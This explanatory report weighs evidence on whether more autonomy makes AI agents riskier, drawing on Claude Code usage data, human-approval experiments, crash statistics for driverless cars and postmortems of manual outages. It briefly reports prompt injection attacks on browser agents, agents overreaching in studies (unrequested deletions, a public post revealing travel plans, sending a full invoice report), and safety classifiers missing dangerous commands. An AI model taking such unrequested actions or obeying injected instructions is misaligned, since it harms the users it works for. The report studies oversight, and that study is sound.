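People were less involved in complex work. They had some part in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws. Anthropic suggests this is because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and because complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom. Complex tasks aren't necessarily dangerous, but finding security flaws is sensitive work, so the tasks where mistakes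 would do the most harm don't always get the closest oversight.

The data has other limitations. All the calls went to one company's models, and nearly half were for software engineering. The researchers couldn't link separate calls into a whole session, so a harmless-looking step in a harmful sequence might get a low risk score. Some customers may have people review an agent's work later, which Anthropic can't see. The sample also mixes real use with tests. Anthropic believes many of the riskiest clusters, including attempts to steal data, were security evaluations, and it can't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real.

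Claude rated both autonomy and risk, so a bias in its ratings could also create a false link between the two. For example, it might tend to rate closely supervised actions as safer than they were.

### How experienced users supervise Claude Code

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, where users have to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of their sessions, and those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work between the agent starting and stopping.

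Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise. New users are in the loop, approving each step, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users move onto the loop and step in only when something looks wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

The interruption rate also doesn't measure how often users stop harmful actions before they take effect. Claude sorted a large sample of interruptions by reason, and the most common, at 32%, was that the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. Few of these reasons have much to do with preventing damage. A user may also interrupt too late, since a deletion takes effect instantly.

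Claude often stops to ask a question, and does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 11% of these stops, it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. This is relevant to Feng and colleagues' Level 4, whose weak point is that the agent has to recognise which actions need permission. Anthropic warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted at least 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes the previous autumn, and then became somewhat shorter. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Autonomy and success increased together, but the company was improving the product throughout, which may explain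 both changes.

Anthropic concludes that rules requiring approval for every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company sells the agents that such rules would slow down. Its data support the narrower conclusion that experienced users choose to supervise differently. Determining whether that is as safe would require counting the accidents under each approach.

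### Approval gates in thirty products

Autonomy varies by type of product as well as by user. Staufer and colleagues graded 30 agents on the five user roles and found that chat assistants were mostly at Levels 1 to 3, because they stop and wait for the next message. Browser agents, which click and type on websites for their users, were at Levels 4 to 5 and gave people little chance to step in before the task was finished. Business platforms were at Levels 1 to 2 while someone was designing an agent, but the finished agent often ran at Levels 3 to 5.

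Eight of the 30 products had known incidents or reported security concerns. The documented incidents were concentrated in browser agents, the most autonomous type, and mostly involved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Two of the five browser agents had known prompt injection vulnerabilities. This seems to support the view that risk rises with autonomy.

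But browser agents also read far more material from strangers than a business agent that works inside a company's own database. HubSpot's agents and Perplexity's Comet browser can both reach Level 5, the top level, but HubSpot's agents work mostly with internal records and tools, while Comet can open a malicious page anywhere on the web. Exposure to such pages could explain the vulnerabilities even if autonomy made no difference. With five browser agents and no usage figures, nobody could separate the two explanations.

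Staufer and colleagues also included only agents that could reach at least Level 2, so they can't compare highly autonomous products with tools that only carry out a person's orders. They did not test the agents. A product with no recorded incidents may simply have had less scrutiny, since 23 of the 30 had no public information about testing by outsiders.

Three coding agents ask for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands. Four browser agents ask only at high-risk steps, such as logging in or paying. Developers therefore tend to put approval gates where they expect the most harm, which affects any later comparison of accidents with and without approval.

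### Collections of AI incidents

Another approach is to start with accidents and work out how autonomous each system was. The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University says it classified nearly 300 of the database's incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, when it stopped.

The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* lists three autonomy levels, which two annotators used to classify each incident independently. At Level 1, the system operates with nobody overseeing it at the time. At Level 2, a person watches and can override it. At Level 3, it only makes suggestions, and a person decides whether to follow them. This numbering is the reverse of nearly every other scale's, so a "Level 1" incident involves the most autonomous type of system.

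The same coding was less useful for judging the size of the harm. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm*, which explains the underlying framework, left severity and spread to future versions, though another version of the coding, the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, has a field for overall severity.

A newer project, MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, covers both autonomy and severity. It uses a language model to rate the severity of each incident in the database for 13 kinds of harm, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. It also classifies autonomy, as part of a separate assessment of threats to national security. A researcher could therefore compare autonomy with severity, but the ratings depend on how accurately the model reads reports from the public. "Negligible" also includes incidents with no reported harm of the kind being rated, so an average across all 13 kinds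 would mean little.

The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes another scheme, which records whether a human or an AI was responsible for the harm. Knowing who was responsible does not establish how autonomous the system was. A criminal who releases a fully autonomous system to defraud people is responsible for what it does, even though nobody supervises it.

Incident counts alone can't give an incident rate, because they leave out the work that went well. In CSET's coding, 82 incidents occurred in information and communication and only seven in finance and insurance. Banks may use AI less or keep their failures private, so the difference doesn't mean that they use it more safely than websites do.

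Incident counts by autonomy level have the same weakness, because they don't include how much work was done at each level. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of 100 incidents involved supervised systems and 40 involved unsupervised ones. If people supervised 80% of the work, incidents were about 2.7 times as frequent in unsupervised work, even though there were fewer of them. If people supervised only half of the work, the unsupervised half had the lower incident rate.

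Comparing severity with autonomy avoids part of this problem, because it depends only on how bad the incidents were once they had happened. But it introduces another, because journalists may report a small mistake by an unsupervised agent and ignore the same mistake by a supervised one. Collections of AI incidents also leave out cases where no AI was involved, such as an engineer deleting a database by typing a command, and those cases matter most to Securify's argument.

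### Driverless taxis and human drivers

Driving is the best-documented field because researchers can calculate crashes per mile. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), funded by American car insurers, has compared human drivers with Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate at SAE Level 4.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, began with the crash reports that companies had to file with the federal road-safety regulator from July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates, they had 977 incidents involving several companies' cars. They then dropped those that happened off public roads, involved manual driving or weren't really crashes, along with two that had no usable description, which left 736.

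Many of the reported crashes were too minor to compare with police records of human crashes. Companies had to report almost any contact, while about half of human crashes are never reported to the police. So the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash, ignoring damage to the car's expensive sensors. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

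Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles without a driver. Human drivers in the same cities had 4.06 crashes per million miles, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but that figure is based on only two Waymo crashes.

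Waymo publishes its own comparison, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles.

| Source and type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues, with an injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Waymo, with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
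| Waymo, with an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Waymo, with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The two comparisons agree closely on injuries, which is reassuring because they use different methods. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues make neither adjustment, but they leave out Waymo's minor incidents.

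The choice of method matters more for single cities. Waymo puts the injury-crash rate for human drivers in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues, who counted the whole urban area, put it at 1.27. Waymo's cars have a lower rate than either figure, but a company with a smaller lead could appear safer or more dangerous than human drivers depending on which benchmark it chose.

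Deaths are too rare for the insurers' study to measure. The driverless cars had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles, but at the human rate they would have had only about one. Waymo's longer record is more informative about severe crashes, with about three that caused a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate.

Some of the gap comes from differences in speed limits and occupancy rather than in driving. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways for both groups, but they couldn't correct for slower streets because they had no mileage by speed limit. Nearly half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Of the crashes with empty cars, 81% caused only property damage, compared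 with 55% of those with passengers.

The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers and old cars without modern safety features, so they don't show how Waymo's cars compare with a sober, attentive person in a new car. On the other hand, the researchers judged that the Waymo car was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes. Waymo's rate of running into the back of another vehicle was 91% lower than the human rate.

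These figures are strong evidence against the rule that more autonomy means more risk, because the most autonomous cars on the road crash less than cars driven by people. The figures are weaker evidence about how risk changes when the same system is under more or less human control, because they come from comparing Waymo's software with ordinary motorists.

A better test would compare Waymo's cars with and without a person supervising them. Twenty-five of the company's reportable crashes happened outside driverless operation. But Waymo publishes mileage only for cars with no human driver, so nobody outside the company can calculate the crash rate for supervised cars.

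The result also applies only to Waymo, not to Level 4 systems in general. Cruise, a rival whose cars were also Level 4, had 41 driverless crashes serious enough to report, but it published no comparable mileage, so its crash rate is unknown. Its programme closed after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into the car's path. A company with a good record has more reason to publish its mileage, so published rates could make Level 4 look safer than it is.

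Records for other levels are even more limited. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes Level 3 cars as very rare and says that Level 5 cars don't yet exist. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) explains that federal rules also require reports of certain Level 2 crashes. Espeland, who works for the regulator, presents the figures as descriptive and makes no safety claims from them. A crash count can't be converted to a rate without the number of miles driven at Level 2.

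### Level 2 assistance

Insurers usually can't tell whether a Level 2 system was on during a crash, so they compare cars that have it with similar cars that don't. IIHS (2024) reports two sets of studies on Nissan and BMW models, one using insurance claims and the other using police reports from 17 states.

Police reports on the Nissan Rogue, a small SUV, seem at first to show that each extra degree of automation prevents crashes. The table compares front-to-rear crashes of Rogues that had crash-avoidance features with those of Rogues that had none. The automation levels follow from SAE's definitions and describe the most the car could do.

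| Equipment on the Rogue | Highest SAE level | Front-to-rear crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warning and automatic emergency braking | 0 | 49% lower |
| The same, with cruise control that keeps its distance | 1 | 54% lower |
| The same, with steering that keeps the car in its lane | 2 | 62% lower |

Jessica Cicchino, the IIHS researcher who did this study, doubted that the Level 2 system caused the last improvement. People use it mainly on fast roads, and below 37 miles per hour its steering works only when the car is following another vehicle. But the apparent benefit was just as large on slow roads, so something else about the cars or their owners had to explain at least part of it.

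Headlights were one possible explanation. The standard headlights on these Rogues were poor, and cars with the Level 2 system were more likely to have acceptable ones. Acceptable headlights reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15%, and the difference between the two groups of Rogues was greatest in the dark. A researcher who had only the crash totals would have credited the automation with the effect of the headlights.

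The other results are less favorable to Level 2. In police reports on BMW models, it had no significant effect on crashes in which a car left its lane. In the insurance data, Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles, and the Level 2 system added no further benefit. IIHS concludes that partial automation is a convenience, like heated seats.

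The cars in these studies date from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better. The insurance claims also include many slow collisions in places where few drivers would have the system on, which could hide a benefit on fast roads. Still, the largest and clearest improvement came with emergency braking, which doesn't change a car's SAE level.

Even a precise count of miles driven with the Level 2 system on would be hard to interpret. *ADAS and Automated Driving* (Moore, 2025) reports that interstate highways are among the safest roads in America, and many drivers use these systems mainly on such roads. Miles driven at Level 2 would therefore look safe even if the system prevented no crashes. Moore, an executive at the insurers' research group, estimates that only 6% of crashes and 7% of road deaths in 2022 were of a kind that systems limited to interstates could address.

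### The selection problem

Records of highly autonomous work come largely from jobs that somebody had already judged safe enough. Drivers choose when to switch on assistance, and companies choose which jobs to hand to an agent, usually based on how much could go wrong. ExxonMobil allows less autonomy where errors are harder to reverse, and some browser agents stop for approval only at steps such as payment. Waymo removes the human driver only after its own safety review.

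This can completely hide a real effect of autonomy. In an invented example, a company has 1,000 routine tasks and 100 dangerous ones, and approval halves the expected loss on both. The company runs most routine tasks without approval and requires approval for most dangerous ones.

| | Routine tasks | Loss per routine task | Dangerous tasks | Loss per dangerous task | Average loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
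| Without approval | 900 | $10 | 10 | $1,000 | $20.88 |
| With approval | 100 | $5 | 90 | $500 | $239.47 |

Abolishing approval would double the losses on every task that now has it. But an analyst who saw only the last column might advise the company to do so, because tasks with approval lose more than eleven times as much as tasks without it. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The analyst could avoid it by analyzing routine and dangerous tasks separately, but not with a database that records only the autonomy level.

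The bias can also make autonomy look riskier than it is. Anthropic's customers were less involved when tasks were complex, and agents probably make more mistakes on those tasks, so unsupervised work could have a worse record than supervised work even if supervision did nothing. Users' experience may have the opposite effect. People who have used Claude Code for hundreds of sessions approve actions automatically more often, but they may also write clearer instructions and choose more suitable tasks. If their sessions go well because of that skill, automatic approval could look safer than it is. Nobody has measured these influences well enough to know which is largest, so a weak link between autonomy and harm in usage records is poor evidence for or against the claim that autonomy adds risk.

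Researchers could match similar jobs at different autonomy levels if agents' logs included the task, the permissions, the possible damage and the outcome. Supervised mileage from Waymo would allow a similar comparison, although companies put people behind the wheel mainly during development and testing, when the software is least proven. The clearest evidence would come from cases in which nobody chose the level to suit the job. For example, a company could stop requiring approval for a random half of its routine tasks and compare the losses, or an experimenter could give the same actions to human approvers and an automatic one.

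## What experiments show about human approval

Most autonomy scales give an agent a lower level if it has to wait for a person's approval. But an approval gate reduces losses only if the person refuses harmful actions, and in recent experiments people often approved them.

### A dangerous command in 1,053 sessions

Claude Code used to ask its user to approve each action by default. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. In this mode, an AI classifier checks each action and blocks any that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents Anthropic's evidence for the change, including a controlled experiment on human approval.

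Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way.

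The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped a command, and the rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

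Using the check and a human reviewer together would have stopped 800 more commands than the reviewer alone, but only six more than the check alone (89.6% rather than 89.0%). In terms of the simple loss model, the arrangement with less human involvement had a much higher interception rate.

People and the check also tended to miss the same commands. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that got past the check, instead of six. If a company uses both, multiplying the two miss rates would therefore understate the remaining risk.

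Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. Human approval therefore stopped very few dangerous commands late in a long session, even though the agent's autonomy level hadn't changed. Some of the decline could come from differences between testers, if those who approved quickly also got through more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random.

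The artificial setting could have affected the result in either direction. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and some may have guessed, correctly, that the command couldn't do any damage. But people who know that someone is evaluating them may be more careful than usual.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome. It reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, or proposed code changes. Before the article appeared, Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, asked the company about safety. Cat Wu of Anthropic replied that evaluations were coming and that, for the main risks, auto mode was already far safer than the average human reviewer. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss because of Anthropic's commercial interest, but Anthropic chose which commands counted as clearly dangerous, and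 a different choice could have narrowed the gap.

A check that blocked every command would score 100%, so false alarms matter too. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for this experiment. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier company figure of 0.4% for real traffic, along with a miss rate of 17%. Ji, Li and colleagues then tested the check on deliberately ambiguous requests, in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or risk was not. Across 253 actions, the check missed 81.0% of those it should have stopped and blocked 19.8% of those it should have allowed, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* Some of the misses occurred because the check did not monitor file edits.

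Anthropic has since strengthened the check. In a test with the safety company Apollo Research, the check missed 7% of synthetic attacks, down from 12%. But the 89% figure is for obvious dangers, and unclear instructions often cause trouble too. People might also do badly on Ji and colleagues' cases, so those results don't show that a human reviewer would be a better choice for them.

### Harm in flagged sessions

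Anthropic also compared the two arrangements in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

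Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This comparison is observational because users chose their own mode. Some people may have kept manual approval for their most dangerous work, and experienced users may have preferred auto mode, as Anthropic's February 2026 usage study would suggest. Either pattern could make manual approval look worse than it is.

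The percentages are also hard to compare because they are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each contain severe harm. The pipeline flags 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones. The shares would then be 6.3% and 2.4%, as Anthropic found, even though the two modes were equally safe. This could happen if, for example, long unsupervised runs contained more activity that looked suspicious. The pipeline might instead flag more harmless sessions in manual mode, in which case auto mode's real advantage would be larger than it appears. To settle this, Anthropic would have to publish the total number of sessions and the number flagged in each mode.

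The two figures also leave out harm that a user explicitly requested. If an engineer tells the agent to delete the wrong database and it obeys, the session doesn't count, so the comparison can't show how dangerous people's own instructions are.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the low rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic contrasts this rate with the one for plans, which the agent presents before starting work and users reject 39% of the time.

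People can judge a plan more easily than a raw command. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, point out that plans and previews of file changes give reviewers the most information, while the typical permission prompt shows a raw command on a single line. But many of the plan rejections may be requests for a different approach, unrelated to safety, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't measure how often reviewers stop unsafe actions.

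Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve prompts without reading them after seeing too many. In a survey of 16 agent users, *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that only three read prompts carefully and that 13 chose "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. The sample is tiny, but Anthropic's records from June 2026 fit the same pattern. Nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule allowing certain system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

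*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as evidence that users want the tool to decide for them, since they may keep approving because they are tired or in a hurry.

Fatigue can also contribute to real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and problems with user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, some of them among the 80, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do to the files. Too many approval prompts can therefore lead people to turn them off, and the agent then runs at a higher autonomy level than its maker intended.

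### Automation complacency

People tire as the number of prompts grows. They also become complacent, watching a system less closely once it has worked well for a while. In Anthropic's experiment, the number of prompts and the run of harmless commands grew together, so either fatigue or complacency could explain the fall from 17% to 5%.

Researchers knew about the problem long before AI agents. The classic statement is Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Its central irony, as *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, is that automating routine work turns people into supervisors but deprives them of the experience they need to step in when the automation fails.

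A 2014 meta-analysis tested this idea on 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation (DOA). Three of the four researchers behind it later defended it in a reply to critics, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues' *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The "lumberjack effect" is named for trees, which fall farther the taller they are.

The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1. While the automation worked, performance tended to be better with more automation (an average tau of 0.51 across 16 experiments). After it broke down and people had to take over, performance tended to be worse with more automation (−0.34 across nine). People also tended to be less aware of what was going on at higher degrees of automation (−0.29 across 11).

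The effect was strongest when researchers compared software that only analyses information with software that also selects an action. Across six such experiments, the correlation with routine performance was 0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The second figure seems to come from only two of the six, so its size is uncertain. AI agents that need human approval are software of the second kind, because they select the action before a person approves it.

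Jamieson and Skraaning, the critics, consider complex systems essentially unpredictable and prefer to draw principles from observing them rather than predict performance from experiments. Their own study found no effect of the degree of automation, but Wickens and colleagues reply that it was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect. Most of the 18 experiments used students, which gives the critics some support.

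The meta-analysis measured how well people took over a task, which is different from refusing a bad command. It gives some support to the view that risk rises with autonomy, because people seem to become less able to step in when a system fails as it does more for them. It also gives reason to doubt approval gates, which rely on people who have done little of the work.

### Giving reviewers better information

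People do much better when they can understand what they are approving. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, each described in plain language. Seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

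In one of the three groups, 34 people had to approve every action, and they blocked 59.6% of the overreach. Of these people, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, 35% allowed the permanent deletion of an old timesheet, and 21% allowed a public post revealing that the user was travelling. Excluding the call, which many people might welcome, the group blocked about 68%.

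In a second group of 44 people, a model approved eight routine actions and left the other ten, including every one that overreached, for the person to decide. This group blocked 53.9%, so fewer prompts did not lead to better decisions. But eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

The third group of 35 people set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This group blocked about 40% of the overreach, 20 percentage points less than the first group after statistical adjustment. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually approved when the assistant asked. They had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went through.

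Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control. A company that surveyed its users could easily conclude that the weakest arrangement worked as well as the others.

Some harmful actions look harmless in isolation. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the invoice totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a report. The recipient is correct, but the report contains every invoice. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better approval prompt helps people notice such problems. Each of 80 volunteers used one of four prompt designs to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

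| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the overall effect | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

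Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging the facts better may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but the estimated 7.9-point drop after adjustment is uncertain, with a range from a 19.7-point drop to a 3.8-point rise. People also took twice as long with the best design as with the simplest, and refused slightly more safe requests. At 33 seconds each, 100 approvals would take about 55 minutes, which would be hard to sustain with an agent that asks hundreds of times a session.

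Even with the simplest prompt, the refusal rates are far above those of Anthropic's testers. One likely reason is that bad requests were common, making up half of the total here and seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study, while Anthropic's testers saw only one in a session. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare, as they usually are in real work. Even with the best prompt and no other task, people fell short of the 90% that Nagaraj and Lee assumed for their reviewers.

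Hossain and colleagues also tested the software behind their best design as an automatic gate, with no person involved. The software tracked where each file's contents came from and compared every proposed action with the user's instructions. The gate cut runs with unauthorised effects from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 out of 120 for another. Each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. This is evidence from outside Anthropic that an automatic check can stop most harmful actions, although the researchers assumed that the software had a complete and trustworthy record of what the agent did.

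### Checking finished work

Some agents ask for review only after they have finished. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that this is too late for actions that are costly or irreversible, and that people can't reliably find errors from the results alone.

Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well programmers find errors in a coding agent's work. They asked 36 people to complete six Python tasks each with the agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

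Participants who found a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, while beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task that had failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These samples are small, and overall people caught about 40% of hidden defects whether or not they had already seen a failure.

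Better displays don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a screen that lists a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and links each to the evidence. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged whether an agent had answered questions correctly, and were right 77% of the time with the new screen and 73% with an ordinary activity log.

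That difference has an effect size of 0.18 standard deviations, which is small and, with 12 people, indistinguishable from zero. When participants correctly spotted a wrong answer, they took about 230 seconds with the new screen, down from 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7, a large effect (0.85). In an earlier study by the same team, people often accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

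### Conditions in which supervision helps

Reviewing an agent's work earlier in a task can at least save time. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that weighs the time a person spends checking against the time lost when an early mistake forces the agent to redo later steps. In a test with 48 people, confirming at the points the model chose took 13.54% less time than confirming only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. The experiment did not measure harm, but a mistake found earlier also has less time to spread.

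People can also protect an agent from deceptive websites. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested people and agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as boxes already ticked to share personal data. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising an agent. They often stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, even if they hadn't noticed the trick. They almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked, for example before placing an order.

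However, people supervising the agent followed its path and paid less attention to the rest of the page. They failed to notice the manipulation 66% of the time, compared with 59% when they worked alone.

None of these experiments closely resembles ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the field for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of success. In a laboratory, a participant's only job is to review the agent, whereas at work the same person may have a deadline and several agents running at once. But people at work also know their own systems and face the consequences of a mistake.

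Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, even though its testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. Inspecting a few important changes is a different task from approving prompts one after another, and the automated check also lets some dangerous commands through. Both safeguards apply only to what the agent proposes, not to commands that an engineer types directly into a production database.

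## Accidents caused by people acting by hand

In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, deleted the company's live database with a command of this kind. No AI agent took part, and nobody had to approve the command. GitLab and several other organisations have published detailed accounts of such accidents. Australian officials have linked one of these accidents, at the telephone company Optus, to deaths.

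### Single commands

GitLab.com ran on one main database server, and a second server held a copy that could take over if the first failed. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), a surge of activity that evening, partly from spam, left the copy so far behind that it stopped updating. Fixing this meant emptying the second server's data directory and copying everything across again. An engineer emptied the directory, but the copying program then produced no useful output. It was waiting for the main server to start sending data, which is normal, but neither GitLab's instructions nor the program's manual made this clear.

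At about 23:30 UTC an engineer guessed that leftover files were causing the trouble and decided to empty the directory again, but this time ran the command on the main server by mistake. The engineer stopped it a second or two after noticing, but it had already removed about 300 GB.

GitLab had several ways to recover, and nearly all of them failed. The second server was already empty. The daily backup program was the wrong version for the database and had been stopping with an error. The receiving mail server rejected the program's email warnings because they lacked the right authentication. GitLab had never turned on disk snapshots for its database servers because it assumed the other backups were enough. Nobody was responsible for testing those backups.

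An engineer happened to have made a copy by hand about six hours earlier for an unrelated test. Because of that copy, GitLab lost a little over six hours of changes instead of almost 24 hours of data. The loss affected about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts, but the stored code survived. Copying the data back from slow disks took about 18 hours, and the site was down for about that long.

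Four weeks later, a mistyped command took down part of Amazon S3, a service that stores files for other companies' websites and applications. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, explained the cause in its *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)*. An employee investigating a slow billing system followed established instructions and ran a command to take a few servers out of service. One of the inputs was wrong, so the command removed more servers than intended.

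Those servers supported two other parts of S3, one that tracks where every file in the region is stored and one that finds space for new files. Both lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, during which S3 couldn't serve requests. The restart was slow because S3 had grown enormously in the many years since Amazon last fully restarted either part in its larger regions. The disruption lasted from 9:37 a.m. to 1:54 p.m. Pacific time, and other Amazon services that rely on S3 failed too. For the first two hours, staff couldn't update the status of individual services on the company's public status page because the program for doing so also depended on S3. AWS gives no estimate of what the outage cost its customers. The tool lacked a limit on how many servers it would remove and how fast.

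Unlike those two commands, which were supposed to delete or remove something, a ping sweep only sends a short message to every address on a network to see which devices reply. *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes two sweeps that went wrong. During one, on a network that controlled nine-foot robot arms, an arm on standby swung around 180 degrees. The person in the room happened to be standing out of its reach. The other sweep, meant to list the devices at a chip factory, froze a control system and ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers.

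In a third case, a gas utility hired consultants to test the security of its office network. The consultants strayed into a part that was directly connected to the pipeline controls. The controls locked up, so the utility couldn't send gas through its pipelines for four hours. The utility could have prevented this by separating the two networks, or the consultants could have prevented it by checking where their test might lead.

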